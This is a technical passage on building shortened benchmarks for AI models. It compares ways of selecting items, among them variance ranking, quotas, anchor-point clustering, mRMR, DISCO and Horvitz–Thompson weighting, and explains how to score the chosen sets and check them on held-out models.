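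### Quotas for capabilities and difficulty levels

A quota fixes how many items come from each capability, and the builder then picks the best items within each one. This guarantees that every capability is represented. However, some weaker items get in where a capability has few good ones, and someone must first sort the items by capability.

The builder also has to choose the size of each quota. Proportional quotas preserve the full benchmark's mix of questions, including any imbalance its makers did not intend. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found in *The Flaw of Averages* that questions on biological concepts dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that also covers physics, chemistry and geography. A model that is good at biology can therefore outscore one with a broader knowledge of science.

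Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called *harmony* to detect such problems. They group items for which a model gives similar probabilities to possible answers, and calculate the model's accuracy aᵢ on each group. If group i holds a share wᵢ of the items and μ is the model's overall accuracy, then

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ, and H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k,

where k is the number of groups and b sets how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the average. Harmony, H, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the pᵢ are equal. If a model is equally accurate on two groups but one holds 90% of the items, harmony is 0.47. If three equal groups have accuracies of 80%, 80% and 50%, harmony is 0.63.

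Harmony can be perfect even when accuracy differs widely between groups. If two groups of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 50%, both are 20 points from the average, so they keep equal weight and harmony is 1. Harmony therefore can't replace a table of accuracy by group.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and removed between 5% and 50% of the items from each because they were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed steady on benchmarks with high harmony but changed significantly on those with low harmony. Part of this difference arose because they cut more items where harmony was lower. Still, the result shows that a score can depend heavily on how many near-copies of a question the benchmark contains.

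Difficulty quotas work the same way, with a fixed number of items at each level. Like the graded set, they preserve the test's ability to separate models at the top and bottom, but they leave fewer items for the middle, where most of the panel may be. *metabench*, a method by Kipnis and colleagues, divides the panel's range of estimated abilities into as many bins as the test has items and takes the most informative item for each bin. The method needs a large panel to estimate the item curves.

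Item selection has to account for difficulty and capability together. If every model passes 95% of the arithmetic items and fails 95% of the long proofs, keeping only items with pass rates from 30% to 70% will remove almost all of both. But setting a quota for each combination of capability and difficulty leaves few items for each. Nine capabilities at five levels of difficulty make 45 combinations, so a test of 90 items has two for each, and some combinations may have no sound items.

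### One item from each cluster

Clustering finds groups in the data instead of relying on labels. In the *anchor points* method, which Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2024, the builder groups items that have similar columns in the response matrix. The item nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its anchor, weighted by the cluster's share of the benchmark. Suppose three clusters hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the items. A model that passes the first and third anchors and fails the second gets an estimated score of 70%.

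This preserves the mix of response patterns in the full benchmark. Items that every model passes form a cluster of their own, so they keep their weight in the score even though only one or two remain in the test. But one anchor's result then stands for many items, so a chance failure on the first anchor above would lower the estimate by 60 points. Real tests use far more anchors, but large clusters still carry this risk.

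Clustering items by models' results also leaves out their subject matter. If the same models pass a history question and a chemistry question, the two are identical in the response matrix, and the method may keep only one. But the next model may do well in chemistry and badly in history. With a small panel of models, such coincidences are common and the clusters are unstable. Yao and colleagues learned a profile of each item from the panel's results, then compared the similarities between items when the profiles were based on different models among their 18. The agreement between these similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark.

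Items can instead be grouped by their text, which doesn't change with the panel of models. Yao and colleagues got their best results from text with a method called *facility location*, which chooses items so that every item in the full collection has a close match in the short test. With 80 items, the average error was 5% for overall scores and 14% for capabilities. They also used a form of quota, treating items from different benchmarks as having nothing in common so that an item from one could not stand in for an item from another. However, items with similar wording can differ in difficulty, and the text alone can't reveal a faulty answer key.

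### Rewarding relevance and penalising overlap

A greedy method builds the set one item at a time, each time adding the item that contributes most given those already chosen. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, use a rule called *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR). It relies on *mutual information*, I, which measures how much knowing one result reduces uncertainty about another. The first item is the one with the most information about models' full-benchmark scores, Y. After that, with a set C already chosen, the next item is the one with the highest value of

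g(i) = I(Xᵢ, Y) / [(1/|C|) Σⱼ I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)],

where Xᵢ is the panel's results on item i, the sum covers every item j in C, and |C| is the number of items in C. The top of the fraction is the item's relevance, and the bottom is its average overlap with the chosen items.

The six models show how the rule works. Suppose the benchmark consists of the five items in the repeated set and the other four items from the graded set. The first choice is an item that the top three models pass. The candidates for second place compare as follows, in bits:

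| Candidate | Relevance | Overlap with the first item | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another item that the top three pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Passed by the top two, or by the top four | 0.92 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Passed by the top model only, or by all but the last | 0.65 | 0.19 | 3.4 |

The copy has the highest variance and relevance, but it comes last. Repeating the process selects all five levels of the graded set before any copy. Ranking by variance would have chosen the five copies.

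Dividing relevance by overlap lets very low overlap make up for very low relevance. An item with a relevance of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.005 gets a value of 10, well above the best candidate in the table, even though its results may be mostly chance. Requiring a minimum level of discrimination prevents this. Bowyer and colleagues also tried subtracting the overlap instead of dividing by it, and found that division predicted full scores better.

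Mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships, so an item that only weaker models pass can be rated as relevant as a sound one. When the data changed, mRMR selected the same items more consistently than rival methods, though it performed poorly with very small panels. It chooses items to predict the full score, so it includes a subject only if results on that subject improve the prediction.

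### Evidence from choosing whole benchmarks

Builders face the same problem when they choose benchmarks for a larger collection. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing a few benchmarks and predicting a new model's scores on the others. The data came from 11 tables of public results, one of which covered 5,452 models.

Two of the methods reward coverage. *Explained variance* adds up how much of the variation in every benchmark the chosen ones can jointly predict. The other is facility location, applied here to scores instead of text. It gives each benchmark credit for its single best substitute in the chosen set A:

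F(A) = Σⱼ maxᵢ∈A max(rᵢⱼ, 0),

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the scores on benchmarks i and j. Two rival methods, which come from research on placing sensors, instead choose the benchmarks whose scores carry the most information.

The coverage methods predicted held-out models' scores best when there was enough data to estimate the correlations. Smola also compared facility location with the information methods and three simple baselines. It never did significantly worse than any of them, and it beat each one by a significant margin in roughly 50% to 67% of cases. When explained variance did better than facility location, its lead was at most 0.005 in the share of variation predicted.

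Smola explains the difference with an example of seven tests: three nearly identical chemistry tests, two unrelated tests, a third that roughly averages those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. The coverage methods pick a chemistry test and then the average, which together represent six of the seven. *Entropy*, one of the information methods, picks a chemistry test and then the outlier, because the outlier is the hardest to predict from the test already chosen, even though it doesn't help predict any of the others.

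Whether to leave out the outlier depends on the test's purpose. Suppose the chemistry tests have correlations of 0.9 with each other, the average has a correlation of 0.7 with each of its parts, and all other correlations are zero. Facility location then gives gains of 2.8 for a chemistry test, 2.4 for the average and 1 for the outlier. It leaves out the outlier when there is room for two benchmarks but includes it when there is room for three. If the outlier is the only test of a capability that matters, a quota should reserve a place for it. Smola's results concern scores averaged over many questions. Single items are much noisier, so their correlations are harder to estimate.

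### Items that no longer separate models

Every method that rewards spread or relevance drops the items that every model in the panel passes or every model fails. But items that all the models fail leave room to measure improvement in later models, and items that they all pass can show that a later model has lost an ability earlier ones had.

*DatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the company DatologyAI for models that handle images and text, keeps a reserve of hard items. Its developers started with 33 datasets, sorted them into nine capabilities such as counting and reading charts, and tested 27 models with one to ten billion parameters. They then prepared the items in four steps:

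1. Convert multiple-choice questions to open questions where possible. Elsewhere, rotate the options and require a correct answer every time.
2. Remove questions that models can answer without seeing the image. This took out 72% of the items in the general category.
3. Give every item that all 27 models failed to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, together with the answer key. Discard the item if the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the image is too blurred.
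4. Choose the items on which success correlates most strongly with the models' overall ability.

The fourth step would discard every item that all the models failed. The developers therefore set aside up to 20% of each subset for failed items that GPT-5.2 had confirmed as sound. This check matters because Land and Bikel found in their audit that many items that every model fails have wrong answer keys. If 20 of 100 items are reserved this way and can't yet separate any models, the other 80 give standard errors about 12% larger than 100 items that can.

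*DatBench* measures the quality of a subset by adding up its items' correlations with ability. For document understanding, the best 40% of items supplied about 90% of the full set's total. The paper favors this measure over agreement with the full ranking because even random subsets can rank a panel that mixes very weak and very strong models. But the sum doesn't account for overlap between items. If the six models in the earlier example are equally spaced in ability, the sum is 4.4 for the repeated set and 3.8 for the graded set, so the set that can't rank the models scores higher. *DatBench* limits this problem by choosing items within each of nine capabilities, but items within a capability can still overlap.

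The developers recommend the short version, which runs 13 times faster on average, for frequent tests during development. For final results they recommend *DatBench-Full*, which keeps all the items that survive the first three steps. This also reduces the harm from a poor selection, because a capability that the short version covers badly still gets a proper test before release.

The reserve in *DatBench* contains only hard items, so a builder who wants to catch regressions has to add easy ones. Suppose every panel model passes 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and a new model, compressed to run more cheaply, fails 30 of those 300. Its full score drops by three percentage points, but a test with only items on which the panel models' scores differ shows no change. A random sample of 30 of the easy items has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the failures. Rerunning a failed item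 shows whether the failure was chance. The easy items should have their own score, because a few failures among them would hardly move the main score.

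## Scoring models on the chosen items, and how accurate this has been

The simplest score for a new model is the share of the chosen items that it passes. On high-variance items, this share does not estimate the model's score on the full benchmark. A better estimate requires either data from the panel or a random choice of items.

### Correcting the plain average

Suppose every model passes 40 of a benchmark's 100 items, and every model fails another 20. Each of the remaining 40 is contested, meaning some models pass it and others fail it.

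| | Contested items passed | Score on contested items | Full-benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 40 | 75% | 70% |
| Model B | 20 of 40 | 50% | 60% |

The score on contested items is five points too high for A and ten points too low for B, and it stretches the gap between them from 10 points to 25. A simple formula corrects this:

full score = 0.40 + 0.40 × contested score.

The formula gives 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70 for A and 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.60 for B, which are their true scores. In each sum, the first 0.40 is credit for the items that every model passes, and the second is the contested share of the benchmark.

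The formula assumes that a new model passes all 40 easy items and fails all 20 hard ones. If it passes five of the hard ones, its true score is five points higher than the formula gives. This error is most likely with models stronger than the panel.

The formula also needs results on all 40 contested items. Suppose a builder keeps only the ten on which the panel split most evenly, and A passes seven of them and B passes four. The formula then gives 68% for A and 56% for B, instead of 70% and 60%, because both models did better on the 30 contested items the builder left out.

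### Learning the correction from the panel

Regression uses the panel's past results to learn how scores on the short test relate to full scores. The simplest version fits a straight line. If A and B were the panel, the line through their results on the ten items would be

full score = 46.7% + 0.333 × short score.

This gives 70% for A and 60% for B, and it predicts 63.3% for a new model that passes half of the ten items. A line always fits two models perfectly, so a tester needs many more models to measure how far off the predictions are.

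A straight line treats all the chosen items alike. Giving each item its own weight uses more of the data, but if there are more items than panel models, many different sets of weights fit the panel perfectly. *Ridge regression* settles the choice by penalising large weights. It finds the weights w that minimise

Σₘ (yₘ − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢxₘᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where yₘ is the full score of panel model m, xₘᵢ is its result on item i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

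Bowyer and colleagues also use *kernel ridge regression*, which takes account of pairs of items. For right-or-wrong items, it predicts a new model's full score as

Σₘ αₘ(cₘ + 1)²,

where cₘ is the number of chosen items that both the new model and panel model m pass, and αₘ is a weight fitted to the panel's scores. Squaring the count brings in the products of pairs of results. Passing two particular items together can therefore raise the prediction by more, or less, than the two items would separately.

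### Weighting items by their chance of selection

A tester can also avoid predicting from the panel altogether. Each item i gets a known chance of selection, πᵢ, and the tester divides the model's result on each selected item, sᵢ, by that chance. For a benchmark of N items, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ sᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the selected items. Statisticians call this the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it appears. Over many random selections, each item contributes πᵢ × sᵢ/πᵢ = sᵢ on average, so the estimate is correct on average for any model, however different it is from the panel.

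Suppose each contested item in the 100-item benchmark has a 1/2 chance of being selected and every other item has a 1/10 chance. A typical selection then contains 20 contested items, four easy ones and two hard ones. If A passes 15 of the contested items and all four easy ones, its estimated score is (15 × 2 + 4 × 10)/100 = 70%. If one more easy item happened to be selected, the estimate would rise to 80%. Drawing a fixed number of items at random from each group (20 contested, four easy and two hard) prevents such jumps. The standard error for A is then 2.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for 26 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

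In this design, cross-model variance determines how many items come from each group, and the items within each group are drawn at random. A builder who takes only the items with the highest variance can't use the method. Those items had a selection probability of 1, so each represents only itself, and the rest had a probability of 0, so no choice of weights can make up for their absence.

Anchor points also carry weights, but the item nearest a cluster's centre isn't chosen at random. The weighted score is accurate only if the new model does about as well on the rest of the cluster as on the anchor. Rubinstein and colleagues tested a method of this kind, using the centre of each cluster and Horvitz–Thompson weights, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With 100 images, its average error was 3.05 percentage points, about the same as the 3.03 points for a plain average over random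 images.

### High-variance items in the audio study

The audio study by Gan and colleagues provides the clearest evidence against choosing items by variance alone. Running all 18 models on the full benchmark took about 1,520 GPU hours and $2,400 in fees. The table compares methods of choosing items using the results of 12 models. For each method, it gives the correlation between the other six models' scores on the short test and their scores on the full benchmark, averaged over 300 trials.

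| How the items were chosen | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| At random, balanced across tasks | 0.559 | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.959 |
| Spread over ten difficulty levels, balanced across tasks | 0.608 | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Anchor points, from the panel's results | 0.797 | 0.907 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
| Anchor points, from results, text and sound | 0.651 | 0.934 | 0.963 | 0.977 |

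The high-variance sets also ranked models less accurately. With 200 items, they put about 18% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with about 8% for random sets. Errors due to chance shrink as a test grows, but even 1,000 high-variance items did not match random sets, which suggests that they measured something different from the full benchmark.

The best-supported explanation is the lack of task quotas. Because all tasks count equally in the full score, an item in a 64-item task counts nearly eight times as much as one in a 500-item task. The variance method ignores which task an item belongs to, and Gan and colleagues state that it may represent tasks unequally. The difficulty-based method, which used the same 12 models but balanced the tasks, slightly outperformed random selection. However, it also covered every level of difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect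 of balancing tasks.

Mixed scoring scales are another likely cause of the poor result, though this link is an inference. Right-or-wrong items probably displaced items with partial credit. In three of the tasks, with 1,080 items in total, a model compares the speech of two people learning English. If the 12 panel models guessed between the two speakers, about 244 of these items would split the panel six against six. That is enough to fill a 200-item test with items that have maximum variance but give no information about ability.

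The small panel can't be the whole explanation, because anchor points did well with the same 12 models. Gan and colleagues suggest that the shortage of models hurt the methods that learn to predict full scores, but they don't say this about the variance method.

Plain averaging may also have contributed. The paper does not specify how it scored the high-variance sets, but it describes weights and fitted predictors only for other methods, which suggests that it used a plain average here. A correction like 0.40 + 0.40 × contested score would not have helped, because multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. Weighting tasks differently might have helped, but learning the weights from 12 models is risky. Ridge regression lowered the correlation for random sets from 0.959 to 0.940 with 200 items, and from 0.856 to 0.791 with 50.

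Gan and colleagues also tried to predict how much people like using a model. They collected ratings after 776 ten-minute conversations with seven of the models. Full-benchmark scores correlated at 0.85 with overall satisfaction. Ridge regression raised this to 0.978 with 100 chosen items and to 0.949 with all the items. Both regression figures are too optimistic, because each correlation covers seven models and the regression had trained on six of them.

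### High-disagreement items with a trained predictor

DISCO combines a similar selection rule with a much larger panel and a trained predictor. Its main measure of disagreement, the *predictive diversity score*, takes the highest probability that any panel model gives to each answer option and adds these up. The score is 1 if every model is certain of the same answer. On a four-option item, it reaches 4 if each option has at least one model that is certain of it.

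Rubinstein and colleagues used 424 openly available models. The panel consisted of 382 models published before 13 January 2024, and about 40 later models served as the check. The method has four steps:

1. Select the 100 MMLU items with the highest disagreement.
2. Run the new model on them and record the probability it gives to every answer option.
3. Compress this record into a smaller set of numbers.
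4. Predict the full score with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees fitted to the panel.

| Items | Scoring | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Plain average | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| 100 random | Random forest | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| 100 with high disagreement | Random forest | 1.07 | 0.987 |
| 100 with high disagreement | Plain average | Not tested | Not tested |

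The error fell from 3.45 to 1.07 points, and the trained predictor accounts for about 70% of that reduction. The choice of items accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in ranking. With the predictor held fixed, high-disagreement items also gave errors 0.25 to 0.35 points lower than random ones on HellaSwag, ARC and the pronoun test WinoGrande. On ImageNet, the error fell from 0.86 to 0.63 points.

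Many benchmark builders would choose high-disagreement items and report the percentage that a model gets right. DISCO didn't test this combination, so its results don't support it. Its random forest doesn't need that percentage, and it can learn from the panel that a certain wrong answer is typical of strong models.

The choice of predictor also affects accuracy. Ridge regression on the same 100 items reached a rank correlation of only 0.918, about the same as a plain average over random items. Ordinary linear regression reached 0.888.

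Panel size had a large effect:

| Panel models | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 382 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.652 | 0.787 | 0.844 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.987 |

With 30 panel models, DISCO ranked new models less accurately than a plain average over random items, which needs no panel and scored 0.916.

Task quotas made little difference. Taking equal numbers of items from each of MMLU's 57 subjects lowered the rank correlation from 0.987 to 0.978. The correlation had a standard deviation of 0.006 when Rubinstein and colleagues repeated the main test with resampled sets of models, so a drop of 0.009 is weak evidence against quotas. Quotas are also less necessary for MMLU than for the audio benchmark, since all MMLU items are multiple-choice and each counts equally in the full score.

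The compute savings depend on whether panel results already exist. Running 385 panel models on all of MMLU would take about 3,284 GPU-hours, and each later test saves about 8.5. A tester who has to run the panel first recovers that time after testing 389 models or training checkpoints. The method also needs access to each model's probabilities and fixed answer options, so it does not suit tasks such as translation or summarisation.

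### What DISCO's theorem proves

Let S be the full score of a randomly drawn panel model and Ŷ its answer to one item. The theorem, which equates the answer's information about the score with the panel's disagreement, then takes this form:

I(S; Ŷ) = H(average of the models' answer probabilities) − average of H(each model's answer probabilities),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The right-hand side, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, is the measure of disagreement.

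The proof assumes that every model has a distinct score, so it can replace information about the score with information about the model's identity. The information about identity is defined as the uncertainty about the answer when the model is unknown, minus the average uncertainty when the model is known.

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of chance, much as repeated runs do for variance. If every model gives two options a probability of 0.5 each, both terms equal one bit and the divergence is zero. But the variance computed from a single run of each model would be high for the same item.

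The weakness is in treating an item that tells models apart as one that measures their ability. Suppose four models score 80%, 79%, 41% and 40% on the full benchmark. One item separates the top two from the bottom two. Another separates the models at 80% and 40% from those at 79% and 41%. Each item gives one bit of information about which model answered. With the first item's result, a tester can guess the model's score as 79.5% or 40.5% and be off by half a point. With the second's, the best guess is 60% either way, and the average error is 19.5 points, the same as with no item.

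Anything that helps identify a model therefore counts as information, including a preference for option C or a mistake peculiar to one developer's models. An item that distinguishes two panel models gets a higher divergence even if both have the same full score, in which case telling them apart doesn't help estimate that score.

The theorem also rates each item separately. If the item that separates the top two models has an exact copy, both get the same high value, even though the copy adds no information. So the theorem identifies the most informative single item, but it does not prove that the 100 highest-ranked items make the best set of 100.

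Because the divergence compares the models' answers instead of their scores, it can also be high for an item that no model passes. If all the models fail a four-option item and split evenly among the three wrong options, their scores have zero variance but the divergence is 1.58 bits. Evidence for DISCO is therefore only indirect evidence for choosing items by variance.

The theorem does not cover the predictive diversity score that produced the main results. Suppose 100 models are each certain of their answers. The diversity score is 2 whether they split 50 to 50 between two options or 99 to 1, but the divergence is one bit in the first case and only 0.08 bits in the second. Rubinstein and colleagues prove bounds that link the two measures, but for 100 models and a score of 2, the bounds allow any divergence from 0.0003 to 6.7 bits. In practice, the two measures performed similarly. On MMLU,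 both gave a rank correlation of 0.987, with average errors of 1.07 points for the diversity score and 1.30 for the divergence.

### Choosing translations for people to rate

*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) shows that a set of high-variance items can rank models well while getting their scores wrong. The researchers looked for ways to reduce the number of machine translations that people have to rate. They used an automatic metric to score every system's translation of every text, then selected the texts on which these scores varied most across systems. They compared this selection with the full set using existing human ratings of the translations.

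The table gives average results for nine language pairs, with between 5% and 50% of the texts selected. *Soft pairwise accuracy* compares the statistical confidence that one system beats another on the selected texts with the same confidence on the full set. It is 100% when the two are identical for every pair of systems.

| Measure | Random texts | Highest-variance texts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft pairwise accuracy | 91.6% | 93.0% |
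| Spearman rank correlation | 0.945 | 0.951 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| Average error in systems' mean ratings | 0.008 | 0.046 |

High-variance texts ranked the systems slightly better than random texts did, but the error in the systems' average ratings was nearly six times as large. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the error to non-random selection, which biases the average. They consider it acceptable because such evaluations usually aim to rank systems. The variance method needed about 81% as many texts as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

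Zouhar and colleagues tested whether a better automatic metric would make variance more useful by taking the extreme case and calculating variance from the human ratings themselves. Accuracy was 92.6%, no better than with the automatic metric. They also tried choosing the texts on which the systems' ranking was closest to their overall ranking. That method scored 93.4% with the automatic metric and 96.2% with human ratings. The second figure is partly circular, because the selection used the ratings it was trying to reproduce. But the variance method used the same ratings and did not improve, which suggests that knowing the size of the differences between systems is less useful than knowing whether they favor the better systems.

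These results also come from an easier test than the audio study's, because people ranked the same systems that were used to choose the texts. When Zouhar and colleagues used four systems to choose texts and ranked the others, the variance method scored 92.5% and random selection 91.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Regression on less repetitive items

The mRMR method favours items that predict the full score and overlap little with each other. It mostly selects items of medium difficulty, which have high variance, but it scores them with regression. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on 13 right-or-wrong benchmarks, keeping 5%, 10% or 15% of the items. With panels of 30 or 50 models, mRMR with kernel ridge regression gave smaller errors and better rankings than the rival methods, including a plain average over random items. With a panel of 15 models, a method based on item response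 theory gave smaller errors than mRMR.

Part of the improvement came from replacing the usual weighted average with kernel ridge regression, which predicted scores more accurately from the same anchor points. On ARC-Challenge, the weighted average missed the panel models' full scores by 8.1 percentage points (root mean square), about twice the error of a plain average over random items. Regression can learn such errors from the panel and correct them.

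mRMR had a smaller advantage on graded scores. On two sets of document summaries, it did not consistently beat a brute-force search that drew 10,000 random sets and kept the one whose regression best predicted the scores of panel models left out of the fit. On programming tasks, Bowyer and colleagues chose items using the chance of success in one attempt, then predicted the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts. Anchor points with regression did best when the sets contained 10% or 15% of the items. An item of medium difficulty in one attempt can be trivial in 64, because a model that solves it half the time is almost certain to solve it at least once.

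The regression also tended to predict scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. The penalty on large weights pulls predictions towards the panel's average. The choice of items also limits accuracy, because two models that pass every chosen item get the same prediction even if one is much better on the rest of the benchmark.

### Where the findings conflict

High-disagreement items worked for DISCO, while high-variance items failed in the audio study. These results are compatible because DISCO learned from 382 models and used their full answer probabilities, whereas the audio study had 12 models and probably took a plain average. DISCO also did poorly with only ten panel models. Regression on random items helped in Rubinstein and colleagues' study but hurt in the audio study, for similar reasons.

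The audio and translation studies are harder to reconcile. Both chose items by the variance of scores and measured how well those items ranked models. In the audio study, the rank correlation with 200 items was 0.766 for high-variance sets and 0.918 for random ones, while in the translation study high-variance texts did slightly better than random ones. The translation study had one kind of task and one scoring scale, and it kept at least 5% of the texts, compared with 1.3% of the audio items. When Zouhar and colleagues took equal numbers of texts from each subject area, variance still beat random selection, by 92.6% to 91.3%. Quotas and a common scale might therefore have made the variance method work in the audio study, but Gan and colleagues did not try them.

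Results also differ on how many panel models a predictor needs. With 30 panel models, Bowyer and colleagues beat a plain average over random items, but DISCO did not. Bowyer and colleagues chose their panels to cover the full range of scores, and their tests kept at least 5% of each benchmark, compared with 0.7% of MMLU for DISCO. The studies also used different predictors, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

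An experiment could settle much of this by testing every combination of three ways of choosing items (at random, by variance, and by variance within task quotas) and three ways of scoring them (a plain average, a fixed correction, and a regression), using the same panel and held-out models throughout. Until someone runs it, a tester with only a dozen panel models has good reason to draw items at random within each task and weight them by their chance of selection. With a hundred or more panel models, a predictor trained on high-disagreement items is likely to be more accurate, provided the tester reports its predictions instead of the percentage correct on those items.

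## Checking the chosen set on models it was not built from

A short test can rank the models used to choose its questions almost perfectly and still give a misleading result for a new model. Some questions were selected because of chance differences in the original models' scores, and a new model may be stronger than those models or make different mistakes. A tester can detect these problems by trying the test on held-out models, which were not used to choose the questions.

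### Luck among the chosen items

Suppose a builder has 16,000 items and 12 panel models, as in the audio study, and keeps the 50 items that correlate most strongly with ability. Even if every item were unrelated to ability, those 50 would all show correlations of about 0.74 or more. With 12 models, chance produces a correlation that high about 0.31% of the time, and 0.31% of 16,000 is about 50. This calculation treats scores as following a bell curve, but right-or-wrong items give a similar result. If the 12 models are evenly spaced in ability and six chosen at random pass each item, about 69 of the 16,000 items will have a correlation of at least 0.77.

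Real benchmarks also contain good items, which makes it harder to tell which items were chosen by luck. Suppose 1,000 of the items have a true correlation of 0.5 with ability and the other 15,000 have none. The 50 best items will then show correlations above about 0.81. Roughly nine of them will be worthless. The other 41 are good, but their correlations are inflated and will fall to about 0.5 among new models. With 100 panel models, practically none of the worthless items would be selected, and the cutoff would be about 0.62, much closer to the true 0.5.

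Edward Cureton demonstrated the effect in a 1950 paper titled *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney*. For each of 29 students, he threw 85 numbered tags on a table and recorded which ones landed with the number showing. He then kept the tags that agreed best with the students' grades and scored each student on them. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the grades. This result was worthless because he had used the same students to choose the tags and to test them. A fresh throw for each student would show no correlation on average.

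### How to run the check

The check has to cover everything the builder learned from the panel, including the number of items and the settings of any regression:

1. Set the held-out models aside before calculating any statistics about the items.
2. Choose the items and fit any predictor using only the other models.
3. Run the held-out models on the whole benchmark, and compare their full scores and ranking with those from the chosen items.
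4. Do the same for many random sets of equal size, with the same quotas for each task.
5. Repeat the process with other divisions of the models.

Step 4 needs many random sets because a single one may be unusually good or bad. If the builder's method uses a predictor, it should also be compared with random items that use the same predictor, since otherwise the comparison can't show whether choosing the items helped.

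How the builder divides the models determines what the check can detect. A random division often puts related models on both sides, such as a model in the panel and a retrained version of it among the held-out models. The check then shows only how well the set works for more models of the same kind. Holding out a whole family tests whether the choice of items depends on how that family answers. Holding out the newest models imitates later use of the set on new models, and holding out the strongest shows how well the set works as models improve.

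Repeating the selection on separate groups of models shows how much it depended on luck. Two random sets of 50 from 16,000 items would share an average of only 0.16 items, so an overlap of 20 would be strong evidence that the method selects items for reasons that hold across models. The groups must not share models, because that inflates the overlap, and two random draws of 12 models from 18 have eight in common on average. The overlap may be small because the benchmark contains many interchangeable items, in which case the two sets should still give new models similar scores. An item with a wrong answer key can be chosen every time, so a large overlap doesn't prove that the items are sound.

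### Close competitors

A high rank correlation can hide many errors between similar models, because pairs with very different scores are easy to rank. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore sorts pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark. It then reports the *minimum detectable ability difference*, the smallest gap at which the short test ranks a pair in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. This is not a demanding standard, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

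One study used results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on MMLU-Pro and other benchmarks. It chose items using up to 300 of the models and repeated each test 50 times. With ten items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Most methods needed much larger gaps. On MMLU, models had to be 12.5 points apart with ten items from tinyBenchmarks and 20 points apart with ten random items. At about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could rank models two points apart. Careful selection therefore helped most in very short tests.

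Two points is still a large gap between competing models. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 eight-billion-parameter models, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least five points, but 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a two-point gap, which ruled out 21% of the pairs. The top model was easier to place than the others. Two-thirds of its comparisons had gaps larger than the 25-item tests needed, compared with one-third for a model in the middle.

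A builder can estimate the required test length in advance. Suppose two models get different results on 20% of the items and their full scores are two points apart. A random set from a large benchmark needs about 350 items to rank them correctly 80% of the time, and about 1,350 to rank them correctly 95% of the time. A report on a short test should state the smallest score gap the test can resolve and the share of correct rankings among pairs with close scores, for example those less than five points apart.

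Yauney and colleagues also checked whether the chosen items worked only for the collection of questions they came from. They split each benchmark in half, chose items from one half, and compared the resulting model rankings with those on the other half. The smallest detectable gap between models hardly changed when they chose one set for the whole benchmark, but it grew slightly when they chose a separate set for each subject.

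### A model stronger than the panel

The 100-item benchmark from the previous section had 40 items that every panel model passed, 20 that every panel model failed and 40 contested items. Suppose a new model passes all 40 easy items, 36 of the contested ones and ten of the 20 that the whole panel failed. Its true score is 86%, but the old correction gives 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.76, ten points too low. Model A, at 70%, then appears to be six points behind the new model instead of 16.

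The missing ten points come from items the short test left out. Running more contested items would not help, because the old correction already used all 40. The weighted random selection from the previous section avoids this bias. With half the contested items and a tenth of the others, the new model would pass, on average, 18 contested items, four easy ones and one hard one, for an estimate of (18 × 2 + 4 × 10 + 1 × 10)/100 = 86%. But the standard error is about seven points, compared with 2.8 for Model A, because only two items represent all 20 hard ones. A plain random sample of the same size would have a standard error of about six points. A builder who expects stronger models should include more of the hard items.

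Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how often this kind of failure happens. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They split the models into a panel and a held-out group, either at random or with the weakest half as the panel and the strongest 30% held out. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

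| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory combined with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
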